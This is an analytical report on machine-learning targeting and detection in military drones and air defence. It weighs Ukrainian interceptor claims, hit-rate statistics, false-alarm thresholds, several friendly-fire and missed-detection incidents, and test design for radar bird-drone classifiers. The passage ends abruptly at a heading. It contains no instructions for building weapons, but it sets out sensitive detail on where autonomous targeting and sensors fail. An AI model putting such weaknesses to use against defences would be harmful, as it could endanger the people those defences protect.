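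Moving targets remain difficult to hit. The makers of two Ukrainian systems claim their systems can hit vehicles travelling at 64 and 80 km/h. But the manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said such drones had trouble homing on moving targets, and Euromaidan Press wrote that Ukraine's AI drones could not hit them reliably. A system could hit a vehicle at its claimed top speed in a demonstration and still miss often in combat.

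Operators told Bondar to expect a hit within a "reasonable" radius, so a drone that reaches a tank may still strike its thickest armour. VGI-9 lets the pilot make small corrections while the link lasts, but without a link nobody can correct the aim or call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

### Avoiding collisions and working together

Collision avoidance replaces the pilot's lookout for trees, wires and other aircraft. Skydio's X10D reconnaissance drone uses six wide-angle cameras to build a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. Thin wires and glass are hard to map this way, and a false obstacle can make a drone swerve unnecessarily. An interceptor must also hit one aircraft while avoiding all others. If the detector labels a friendly drone as the target, the avoidance software will let the interceptor hit it. Engineers can check a simple avoidance rule mathematically, but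 checking the detector that supplies its input is much harder.

Coordination software divides targets and routes among several drones, which otherwise takes several pilots talking to each other. The drones usually have to exchange messages, so jamming can still disrupt them, a problem that onboard software was supposed to remove. Two drones that lose contact may attack the same object and leave another alone. Even if the messages get through, one drone that mislabels an object can send several drones to the wrong place.

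Coordination between drones was still experimental in 2025. Bondar found small Ukrainian trials but no drones that communicated, decided and adapted together. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist who saw six Russian drones with wings of different colours, which they used to recognise one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six. Ukraine had also tried a large drone that carries two FPV drones up to 300 km, though the institute considered it unclear how effective or autonomous it was.

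### Sorting the pictures that drones send back

Reconnaissance drones produce more video than people can watch. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, trains models to find Russian equipment in it. The team has encountered a clear case of distribution shift. In 2022 it trained models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, vehicles stopped passing those cameras and the models became much less useful. Drone footage showed objects at different angles, sizes and resolutions, so the team had to build new training data.

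It wrote labelling rules that cover details such as season and resolution, and set aside test footage of tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. It also dropped the idea of one large model in favour of several small ones, each for a particular kind of footage. CSIS reports that the small models were much more accurate, but does not give the scores.

Software ranks live video streams with a lot of activity above those showing empty fields. This saves analysts time, but a well-hidden unit produces a quiet stream, so they are less likely to look at footage in which the model has missed something. When Bondar wrote, people still did most of the classifying and logging. Her summary also mentions AI replacing 99 per cent of human labour, in a sentence that lists drone footage among other uses. That figure is an estimate by the founder of Griselda for his company's work,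 which is processing text and intercepted calls.

### Small computers

A drone has to carry its computer and power it from a battery, so it can't run as large a model as a ground station can. The Ukrainian interceptor Zirka uses a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card, according to El Español's *Zirka, el dron ucraniano con inteligencia artificial* (2026). The Fourth Law's module, including a camera, costs about $50 to $100. Better chips exist, but Nick Reynolds of RUSI told the Financial Times that their cost is hard to justify in drones that armies expect to lose.

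The processor has to finish its work on one frame before the next arrives:

detection time + tracking time + checking time ≤ time between frames.

At 30 frames a second, the software has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If detection takes 28, everything else has to fit into the remaining five. To save time, developers can use a smaller network, shrink the picture or process fewer frames. A smaller network usually copes less well with unusual views, and shrinking the picture can erase a distant object. Processing fewer frames lengthens the gaps between them, so an interceptor flying at 400 km/h travels 22 metres between frames at five frames a second, compared with 3.7 metres at 30.

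Safety checks take up some of the same few milliseconds. A run-time monitor, which watches the model and triggers a fallback when set limits are passed, needs processing time and memory. So does a second model that checks the first, and a comparison with a thermal camera also needs another sensor. The automatic check that needs the least computing is to reject results with low scores, but those scores come from the model being checked, so a mistake with a high score gets through. Asking a person to confirm the target takes almost no computing, which may be one reason makers rely on it, but it needs the radio link.

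One advantage of small models is that developers can retrain them quickly. SOFX reports that crews can load new networks into one Ukrainian interceptor without returning it to the factory, and the German company Helsing updates its drone software every two weeks. But each new network may make mistakes that the old one did not.

A hobbyist's computer can now run software that recognises a Shahed against the sky. The Kyiv Independent's conclusion that the hardware limits made full autonomy impossible, and were likely to keep it so, therefore seems too strong as a general forecast. It is more convincing for judgements such as whether a person is a soldier, which need better pictures and probably knowledge of the surroundings too.

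### What the hit rates measure

The best-known figure for AI-guided drones comes from Bondar's study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This is an estimate that multiple interviewees from military organisations and companies agreed on, and some of them sell the technology.

The study also describes the gain as three to four times, which fits a starting point of 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, it would be seven or eight times. Operators told Bondar that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so their gain would be about 1.4 to 2.7 times. Azhnyuk gave the Kyiv Independent a similar figure, a rise from 20 to 80 per cent, based on preliminary results from one brigade that uses his products. Bondar also interviewed him, so his figure may not be independent of hers.

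The result also depends on which flights count:

share of launches that hit = share that get within sight of the target × share of those that hit.

If 40 of 100 drones get within sight of their targets and 80 per cent of those hit, the unit has 32 hits from 100 launches, but the maker can truthfully advertise an 80 per cent hit rate. In practice, troops struggled to bring quadcopters within range of a target, according to the manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War, who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years. He called the technology "raw" but found that guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances.

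The effect of a hit can also be hard to judge. *Ukranian Drones*, a press report about the semi-autonomous Bumblebee, describes one that struck the outer wall of a warehouse where human-piloted drones had missed. The strike reportedly made the position untenable for the Russians, but it was unclear whether it had hurt any soldiers. The report's figure of more than 1,000 combat flights comes from a manufacturer's pamphlet.

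Last-second guidance plausibly helps a lot, because it addresses a known cause of failure. Measuring how much it helps would require a count of all launches, including those lost early. Bondar herself suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

### How far use had gone by late 2026

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 it produced that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Ukraine nor Russia was using AI drones at scale, but the Kyiv Independent described AI as fairly standard on FPV drones, mostly for last-second targeting. The accounts differ partly because the institute doesn't count a drone as fully AI-enabled if it only locks onto a target that a person has chosen.

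Interceptors developed quickly in 2026. Azhnyuk had told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian models still lacked AI, but in June the Ukrainian company SkyFall showed journalists its P1-SUN Long. According to a New York Times report copied by The Lowdown Blog (2026), the drone's software put a green square around a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have seen it, and the pilot then flew closer until the shape was clear. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026) gives the detection range as up to 800 metres, while Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long* gives it as up to 1 km.

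SkyFall trained the model on synthetic data and more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. Brave1, a Ukrainian government technology hub, says dozens of companies train on the videos. The size of the collection doesn't show how varied it is. If most of the videos show interceptors reaching their targets, the model will have had few examples of what the camera shows when a pilot loses the target. Videos of propeller-driven Shaheds may also be of limited help with the newer Geran-5, a jet that one analyst likened to a cheap cruise missile.

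SkyFall's largest count of interceptions covers the whole P1-SUN family of drones, whether or not they used AI. A company representative told the news agency Ukrinform that P1-SUN drones had shot down more than 3,500 Shaheds in six months (Konyk, 2026, *Ukrainian-made P1-SUN interceptors have downed over 3,500 Shahed drones in six months*). The company claims dozens of interceptions using AI since November 2025, according to The Public's *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat ‘Shaheds’*, which would be under 3 per cent of the 3,500. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) gives the same figure of more than 3,500 for drones of all types destroyed by all Ukrainian interceptors by May, so either SkyFall accounts for nearly all of those or one of the totals is imprecise.

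Another widely repeated claim is that a Ukrainian company has automated 95 per cent of an interception. It comes from a Telegram post by Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, about a combat test in the Kharkiv region, quoted in InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026). The operator picks a target on a screen and clicks once. The drone then launches, flies to the area, recognises the Shahed and homes in. Fedorov published a video of the interception, but the percentage could refer to steps, seconds or the pilot's actions. On any of these readings, the remaining 5 per cent greatly understates the importance of the operator's role, which is to choose what to attack.

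Fedorov left office in July and founded a defence company. In October he announced that a new interceptor had shot down two Geran-5s over Kyiv. He said the goal was for it to operate without a person, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Former Defense Minister showcases combat results of new interceptor drone*. N1's *Ukrajinci razvili novi dron za borbu protiv najbržih ruskih letjelica* reports that a human operator currently flies it. Reports emerged on 1 November that Zirka had destroyed a Geran-5 at about 400 km/h and an altitude of 3,500 metres. Its software can detect a target up to 1 km away. Once the operator confirms the target, the software follows it and the pilot adjusts the closing speed. That account comes from the developers, and nobody has published the location or conditions.

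Ukraine's national interception rate for jet-powered drones rose at the same time. President Volodymyr Zelensky put it at 57 per cent on 28 September, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New interceptor drone destroys two Russian Geran-5 drones in first week*. For 22 to 28 November, Ukraine's General Staff reported stopping 871 of 1,126 jet-powered drones, or 77.4 per cent, and 91 per cent of other types, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. These are the defenders' own counts, and they include kills by aircraft, missiles and guns as well as drones stopped by jamming. Interceptors are the likely reason for the improvement, according to Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones*, but Ukraine has not explained it. None of these figures isolates the contribution of trained models.

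Some evidence suggests that interceptors' onboard autonomy was still modest in October. Starshield, an American military satellite service, was disrupted from 14 to 24 October, and the interception rate for jet drones fell from 77 to about 74 per cent, according to Institute for the Study of War figures in Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*. Many fast interceptors depended on that link, which they would not have needed if they could do the whole job on their own. The three-point drop could have had other causes.

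### Who selects the target

With VGI-9, the pilot selects a target and the machine follows it. The P1-SUN Long and Zirka also search, so the machine proposes a target and the operator confirms it. The operator can have little time to do so. A P1-SUN at its top speed of 310 km/h closes an 800-metre gap in about six seconds if it meets a Shahed flying at 185 km/h head-on, or in about 23 seconds if it approaches from behind.

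The system in Fedorov's post is harder to categorise, because a person selects a moving symbol on a screen but the drone later has to find the matching object with its own camera. The object it finds will usually be the aircraft the person selected. If another drone is closer to the expected position, however, the software may lock onto that one, in which case the machine has in practice selected the target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the Russian drones with coloured wings detect, classify and select targets themselves, and no operator has to authorise the strike.

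The evidence needed depends on whether a person or the machine selects the target. If a person does, testers mainly need to measure how often the machine loses the chosen object or switches to another. A machine that selects its own targets can also mistake any harmless object it passes for one. If a drone wrongly classifies 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as military, it will find three wrong targets on average when it flies over 300 of them, however well it follows the one it picks.

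Letting a machine choose the target is therefore easier to justify against Shaheds, which carry no crew and have fewer lookalikes in the sky than a military truck has on a road. According to the Kyiv Independent, there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let its long-range attack drones choose their own targets, because these drones spend so much time over Russian cities. The number of friendly aircraft in the sky is also growing. Ukrainian crews sometimes send two interceptors after one Russian drone, so each interceptor's camera may have the other in view.

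## False alarms, missed targets and what each costs

The right threshold for a crew's classifier depends on what a missed drone could destroy, what a mistaken shot could hit and how many harmless objects are in the air nearby. In five incidents between December 2024 and March 2026, a false alarm or a missed target led to deaths, the loss of aircraft or the closure of an airport. Nobody has publicly traced any of these incidents to a trained model on the defending side.

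### When threats are rare

Suppose a site's radar forms 1,000 tracks a day, of which 5 are hostile. The numbers are invented. The classifier is right 98 per cent of the time on hostile tracks and 98 per cent of the time on harmless ones:

hostile tracks flagged = 5 × 0.98 = 4.9

harmless tracks flagged = 995 × 0.02 = 19.9

The classifier gets one track in 50 wrong. Because there are 199 harmless tracks for every hostile one, about 20 of the roughly 25 alerts the crew get each day are false alarms.

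If the developers cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent and change nothing else, the classifier flags one harmless track a day instead of 20. The crew then get about 6 alerts a day, of which about 5 are right. Both versions miss one hostile track every ten days. Catching that track would hardly change the number of alerts, but missing it could matter more to the people at the site than all the false alarms together.

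The share of alerts that are correct also changes from day to day, depending on how many tracks are hostile. In a raid where 200 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, the original classifier flags 196 of them and 16 harmless ones, so 92 per cent of its alerts are right. On a day without attackers, it flags 20 tracks, all of them harmless. Friendly aircraft are still in danger during the raid, because some of the 16 harmless tracks may be theirs and the crew are more willing to fire.

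Real base rates are hard to find. Officials told Congress that more than 27,000 drones were detected within 1,600 feet of the US border with Mexico in the last half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say*. That is about 150 a day. Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*, quote a general who put incursions at "over a thousand" a month, or more than 30 a day. The two counts probably measure different things, since a drone can fly near a border without crossing it. Neither count separates dangerous drones from harmless ones or includes the birds and balloons that a classifier also has to reject.

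### Moving the threshold

In the example, the false-alarm rate fell without any increase in missed targets, which requires a better classifier or sensor. A crew who only raise the threshold on their existing classifier will miss more targets. This table shows three settings of one classifier at the same site, again with invented numbers.

| Threshold | Harmless tracks flagged | Hostile tracks missed | False alarms in 100 days | Missed targets in 100 days |
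|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 0.5% | 7,960 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 1,990 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 12% | about 100 | 60 |

To choose between them, a commander has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed target. Call that number k. Then, counting in units of one false alarm,

total cost = false alarms + k × missed targets.

Over 100 days, the middle setting costs 1,990 + 10k and the highest costs 100 + 60k. Of the three settings, the highest costs least if k is below about 38, the middle if k is between about 38 and about 800, and the lowest if k is above that.

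The value of k depends partly on what the crew are defending. A drone that reaches an empty shed does much less harm than one that reaches a barracks. It also depends on what follows an alert. If an alert only turns a camera, a false alarm takes up a few seconds of somebody's attention, and at a barracks k could be in the thousands. If an alert sends everyone to a shelter, false alarms interrupt sleep and work, and after enough of them people may stop going. If an alert launches a missile, a false alarm can kill a friendly crew, and k may be below one. A single site therefore needs a low threshold for taking a closer look, a higher one for sounding the siren and the highest for shooting.

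A similar calculation applies to a single object. If p is the chance that it is hostile, and a shot would certainly stop it, firing has the lower expected cost when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a mistaken shot.

With the original classifier, a flagged track has about a 20 per cent chance of being hostile, so firing at every alert makes sense only if a missed target does at least four times as much harm as a mistaken shot. With the improved one, the chance is about 83 per cent, and firing makes sense even if a mistaken shot does nearly five times as much harm as a missed target. Crews who have time can also wait and look again, which is often the best choice.

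Other air traffic affects how many false alarms occur and how much harm each one does. Governments can sometimes reduce that traffic. In October 2026, US authorities restricted drone flights below 400 feet in a strip extending 1.15 miles north of the Mexican border (Gallegos, 2026, *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions*). If hobbyists and businesses comply, a drone in that strip is more likely to belong to a smuggler, so operators have more reason to trust an alert there. The restriction does not reduce false alarms caused by balloons and birds.

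### A friendly jet identified as a missile

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg follow the same engagement sequence as a battery on land. On 22 December 2024 the ship was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, under attack from drones and anti-ship missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi rebels. Her crew mistook two American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile struck. The second jet's crew saw a missile pass one or two aircraft-lengths behind them. They said its motor had burned out, but Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped it.

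Several things had gone wrong before anyone fired. The ship's IFF had been failing on and off, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift then took over without knowing about the IFF fault, so the returning jets appeared on its screens as unknown. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. After someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

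Investigators mainly blamed the ship's captain. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" because the information available to the crew, taken together, did not support it. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), emphasises the lack of joint training. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only 7 of the previous 45 days.

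Conventional software contributed too. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF did not work properly with Aegis, the ship's combat system, and that other ships had the same problem. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. None of the public accounts mentions machine learning. On the available evidence, the incident resulted from combined failures of older automation, people and procedures.

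A better classifier might have helped a little. Unlike an attacking cruise missile, a jet slows down to land, so a model trained on tracks of both could have cast doubt on the label. But the crew already had several indications that the aircraft were friendly, and one more might not have changed the decision. A classifier also couldn't have repaired the IFF or ensured that the new shift knew it was faulty. The crew had good reason to fire on weak evidence, since a real missile could have hit a ship full of people. But friendly aircraft weren't reliably marked that night, and firing on weak evidence is tolerable only with reliable marking.

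### Two laser shots near El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for what was meant to be ten days, but reopened it about eight hours later. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had fired a laser at what it believed was a Mexican cartel's drone. According to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an unnamed official said CBP had shot down the object, which now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times said the laser hit nothing. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the authorities had dealt with a drone incursion, but the city's representative in Congress said Congress had been told something different.

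The balloon explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work* notes that The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post also suggested a balloon, though all these reports could come from the same few officials. In June, a New Mexico congressman was still asking for an official report on the closure (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

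Axios' *Laser weapon that shut down El Paso's skies was LOCUST system* (2026) confirmed that the weapon was a 20-kilowatt laser called LOCUST. Press accounts don't describe how the operators identified their target, so it isn't publicly known whether a trained model mislabelled it.

If the object was a balloon, this is the incident in which a better classifier would most likely have prevented the mistaken shot. A balloon drifts with the wind and has no rotors to produce micro-Doppler. A good camera should also show the difference at close range. But a classifier would probably not have kept the airport open. Muntean and colleagues report that the FAA closed the airspace because the Pentagon wanted to use a laser near an airport with about 100 flights a day before the two had agreed on the risks. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss those risks on 20 February. A correct shot at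 a real drone would have raised the same concern. Most of the harm, including the diversion of medical evacuation flights to a city 45 miles away, therefore came from poor coordination.

About two weeks later, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Members of Congress said the drone belonged to CBP. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP acknowledged only that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. The FAA closed more airspace, but this time commercial flights were not affected.

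In this case a classifier that reported a drone would have been right. The military did not know whose drone it was. To find out, it needed CBP's flight plans or a signal from the drone that identified it as friendly. Again, no public account mentions a trained model.

The Pentagon and the FAA agreed in March to test anti-drone lasers in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). In late August, an Army laser disabled three drones in the Rio Grande Valley (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*). Officials did not at first disclose which side of the border the drones were on. Calculating a false-alarm rate from these three hits requires knowing whose drones they were and how many harmless objects the operators had to sort through.

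### Three jets over Kuwait

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Just after 7 a.m. Kuwait time on 2 March, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* quotes US Central Command's statement that they were "mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

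The press soon blamed a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot instead. The Wall Street Journal reported that Kuwaiti radar detected the jets flying towards Kuwaiti forces and that the pilot of an F/A-18 then fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). The Journal had three sources who knew the investigation's first findings, but Reuters could not verify the story, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. A former pilot quoted in Hindustan Times' *Kuwait shoots down US jets* inferred from the crews' survival that heat-seeking missiles with small warheads had hit the jets from behind. That is consistent with an attack by a fighter, although some ground launchers also fire heat-seeking missiles.

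The two versions may be compatible, because a fighter on patrol can be part of a country's air defences. Central Command declined to comment on whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved. According to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets in September as friendly-fire losses, a label that would fit either version.

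Laird (2026), in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, blames the incident on air defences that did not share one air picture and argues that the US Army's newer command system would probably have prevented it. A shared picture might well have helped, but the article is weak evidence about the cause. It wrongly says that the jets were not hit, and its claim that ground operators took them for missiles conflicts with the fighter-pilot account.

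There is no public evidence that machine learning was involved, and friendly fire of this kind is older than trained classifiers, as the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 show. It is unclear whether the jets' IFF was on. A classifier that recognised the type of aircraft could have been more useful here than in the case of the border agency's drone, because Iran has no F-15s. But if a fighter pilot fired, the classifier's label would have had to reach him in time. He may also have been close enough to see the jets, and the former pilot found it hard to understand how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft.

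The Journal's account also links these losses to a missed drone that had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait about 21 hours earlier and left Kuwaiti forces on edge. If that is right, the miss made the later error more likely, because people who have just seen an attack get through tend to fire on less evidence.

### The drone that no sensor reported

Just before ten in the morning on 1 March, a drone came through the roof of a US command post at Port Shuaiba, south of Kuwait City, killing six people and wounding more than 30 soldiers. The Associated Press obtained the Army's investigation report on 2 December, with more than 50 of its nearly 400 pages fully blanked out. The Army found that neither radar nor "other defensive measures" detected the drone and that no alarm sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

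The reason for the missed detection is not public. A person familiar with the findings told The Washington Post that the drone was a jet-powered Shahed that dived vertically, and military briefers told the families that it used new technology that was "undetectable" at the time, according to Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). The port may also have lacked suitable sensors. One soldier told investigators he knew of no air defence there. Another said the Army's regional command had called counter-drone measures for the site "not a priority", as ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* reports. In the week before the attack, the unit had asked for more protection against drones, but it never arrived, according to International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over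 US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*. The only American air cover the Associated Press could identify was a Patriot system near another base, which was poorly suited to shooting down drones.

The Army nevertheless concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent casualties, and recommended no discipline. An official said the inquiry was meant to establish facts rather than wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press' *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. So the lack of recommended discipline doesn't show that commanders made no mistakes.

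The press accounts of the report do not mention machine learning in the defences. *AI-Enabled Iranian Drone Strike Kills US Soldiers in Kuwait* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, lists the strike under AI on the ground that the drone was "likely using AI for navigation and targeting". That claim concerns the attacker's software, and the OECD labels the text as AI-generated and does not present it as its official view.

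If no sensor recorded the drone, a better classifier would not have helped, because it can only label what a sensor records. It might have helped if a radar received an echo and its software discarded it as clutter, but the published findings don't suggest that this happened. Soldiers heard an unfamiliar sound for about ten seconds before the impact. Microphones could have recorded it, but a model trained on propeller-driven Shaheds might not have recognised a jet, and ten seconds is very little time to reach a bunker.

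The missed detection did the most harm because the soldiers had just been given the all clear. They had been in bunkers since seven o'clock, after the third alarm since the previous evening. The all clear came over a loudspeaker at about 9.38, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. An all clear is based on the absence of detections as evidence of safety, and by Bayes' rule that evidence is weaker the more often the sensors miss.

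Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that another drone is on its way, and that the sensors stay silent 98 per cent of the time when there is none. Silence then reduces the chance of an attack to about 0.6 per cent if the sensors miss 5 per cent of drones, but only to about 8 per cent if they miss 80 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real miss rate at the port. Showing that such a rate is low takes many trials. Staying in the bunkers also has drawbacks, so somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. To do that sensibly, they need to know what their sensors can't detect.

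A better classifier might have saved lives at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan where a drone killed three soldiers in January 2024. The Boston Globe's *Mix-up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, US officials say* (2024) reported that the defenders had mistaken it for a returning American drone. Within about a week, the military's initial assessment was that it had probably flown too low to be detected, according to The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*. Army investigators later found that radar had picked up an unknown object heading for the base and that nobody had assessed it as a threat, Iran Times reports. A mix-up may still explain why nobody reacted, but that account came from unnamed officials in the first days and is not an established cause.

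The explosion came four minutes after the radar contact. A correct label could have given the troops time to take cover, if someone had acted on it. They would still have had no weapon to stop the drone, because the Army had turned down a request for one four months earlier, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). The Army had also refused a request for a radar better able to detect drones.

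## Performance in unfamiliar conditions

Testers measure false alarms and missed targets on recordings from particular sites, drones and days. Error rates can rise when any of these changes, even if no opponent interferes. The test cases come from a distribution P_test(x, y), where x is the input, such as a spectrogram, and y is the correct label. The cases a crew meets come from P_use(x, y). Test results predict performance in use only to the extent that these distributions match. A difference between them is called distribution shift.

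### What can change

Much of the public evidence comes from two rooftop radars overlooking the city at the University of Birmingham. White, Jahangir and colleagues (2023), in *Urban Bird-Drone Classification with Synthetic Micro-Doppler Spectrograms*, used them to record three DJI drones. The Inspire 2 and the Matrice 300 weigh 3.4 and 6.3 kg, and their blades, about 20 cm long, produce strong rotor lines in the images. The Mini 2 weighs 250 grams, and the echo from its 6 cm blades is too faint to show. After training on real recordings of all three, a neural network recognised 94.0 per cent of the large drones' images but only 73.3 per cent of the Mini's. It could do worse on a drone that has no visible rotor lines and was also absent from its training data.

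Later results from the same radars are better. In *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance*, White (2024) reports over 98 per cent accuracy for drones with rotor lines and about 90 per cent for those without. The data covered 564 drone flights and 932 bird tracks out to 5 km. The larger dataset may explain part of the gain, but the two experiments are not a controlled comparison.

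Radar signatures also differ between bird species. *The role of target signatures in bird-drone classification* (Atkinson, Jahangir and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which GPS-tagged birds flew in front of such radars. A gliding buzzard-eagle left one narrow trace, while a homing pigeon, which flaps quickly, also left faint lines on either side of its main trace. These lines were closer together than a drone's. White and colleagues add that several birds flying together leave several traces, which can resemble the rotor lines of a large drone. A classifier trained where most birds glide could therefore raise more false alarms in a town with many pigeons.

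Labelled data on birds is hard to get. The trial with four trained birds of prey produced 18 minutes of data. In White and colleagues' dataset, 97 per cent of the birds were wild and untagged. The researchers selected these birds by the height and duration of their tracks, then checked the spectrograms by eye. This method is reasonable, but it may leave out short or odd-looking tracks, which are probably the most likely to cause false alarms.

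Weather changes a drone's signature as well as the background. In gusty wind, a drone keeps adjusting its rotor speeds, which shifts the lines in its signature. The Birmingham flights took place in conditions ranging from calm air to 17-knot winds and light rain, so they provide little evidence about performance in snow or storms.

Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a drone twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the energy, a loss of 12 decibels. A classifier has to work with this much weaker signal to give controllers more warning. In an example from Ahmad and colleagues, recognising a drone flying at 15 metres a second when it is 3.6 km from an airport's approach path, instead of 1.8 km, gives controllers four minutes instead of two.

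Replacing the sensor can change all of a classifier's input at once. The Birmingham radars are two generations of the same model, and one gives weaker echoes and more artefacts. Each supplied about half of the training images and half of the test images. The experiment shows that one classifier can serve both radars, but it might still perform poorly with a third. Changing the frequency would have a larger effect. At 77 GHz, which some experimental radars use, the same movement produces a Doppler shift more than 60 times as large as at the 25 cm wavelength in the earlier example, so a network trained on spectrograms from one is unlikely to classify those from the other correctly.

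Some failures after a radar is moved come from outdated settings rather than the trained model. Ahmad and colleagues suggest raising the alert threshold near busy roads, where cars cause many false alarms, but warn that wrong background information can make classification worse. If a crew move the radar and miss the set-up step of updating the road map, the system may suppress alerts over an empty field.

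### Why a random split hides the problem

Researchers usually cut each radar recording into many short images. White and colleagues used 5.6-second images, and their training set contained 3,631 drone images from 115 flights, or about 32 per flight. Images from one flight show the same drone in the same weather and against the same background, often at nearly the same distance from the radar.

Suppose a researcher shuffles all the images and puts 60 per cent of them in the training set. Each test image will almost certainly have similar images from the same flight in the training set, because the chance that all 31 others fall outside it is about 0.4 to the power of 31, or less than one in a trillion. The classifier can therefore score well by recognising the flight, and the test won't reveal this.

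White and colleagues avoided this by putting each flight entirely into one set. Their overall accuracy of 89.7 per cent therefore applies to new flights, but only by the same three drones past the same two radars. How far a result carries depends on what the testers held back:

| Held back from training | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Random images | Recognising other moments of recorded flights |
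| Whole flights | Recognising new flights by known drones at a known site |
| A drone type | Recognising drones about as different from the known ones as that type is |
| A site or a radar | Working at other sites or radars that differ about as much |

For an airport that will keep the same radar and worries about a few popular drones, holding back whole flights may be enough. An army that moves its radars and faces new drones needs the stricter tests. To run one, testers can leave out each drone type in turn:

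unseen-type result = lowest, over all types d, of the share of d recognised after training without d.

The lowest detection rate among the three held-out drone types is more informative than the average, since the next drone may resemble the type that was hardest to detect. It is still a rough guide, because only three types were tested. The test also measures only missed targets. To measure false alarms, testers have to keep some birds and locations out of the training data as well.

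White and colleagues used the Mini for nearly a third of their drone images so that the network wouldn't treat rotor lines as the only sign of a drone. The network still missed 27 per cent of the Mini images, and it would probably have missed more if it had been trained on the two large drones alone.

In *Deep learning for radar classification of drones*, Dale (2023) ran stricter tests at Birmingham, using drone models and background clutter absent from the network's training data. A conference paper, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Robust Classification of Drones* (2022), emphasises the strength of the echo relative to the background, which limits how small and how distant a drone can be before classification becomes unreliable. By that reasoning, a large drone of a new type nearby may be easier to recognise than a small, familiar one far away. A performance figure for "unseen drones"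 is therefore hard to interpret without the distances and echo strengths in the test.

Dale raised performance on weak signals by 14 per cent by altering the training examples to add variety, a method called data augmentation. Dale also used software that chose between several networks, depending on the track and the spectrogram, which reduced false positives while still recognising most drones in weak signals. These gains are useful, but augmentation prepares a network only for the kinds of variation its developers thought to include.

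### What added noise can and can't show

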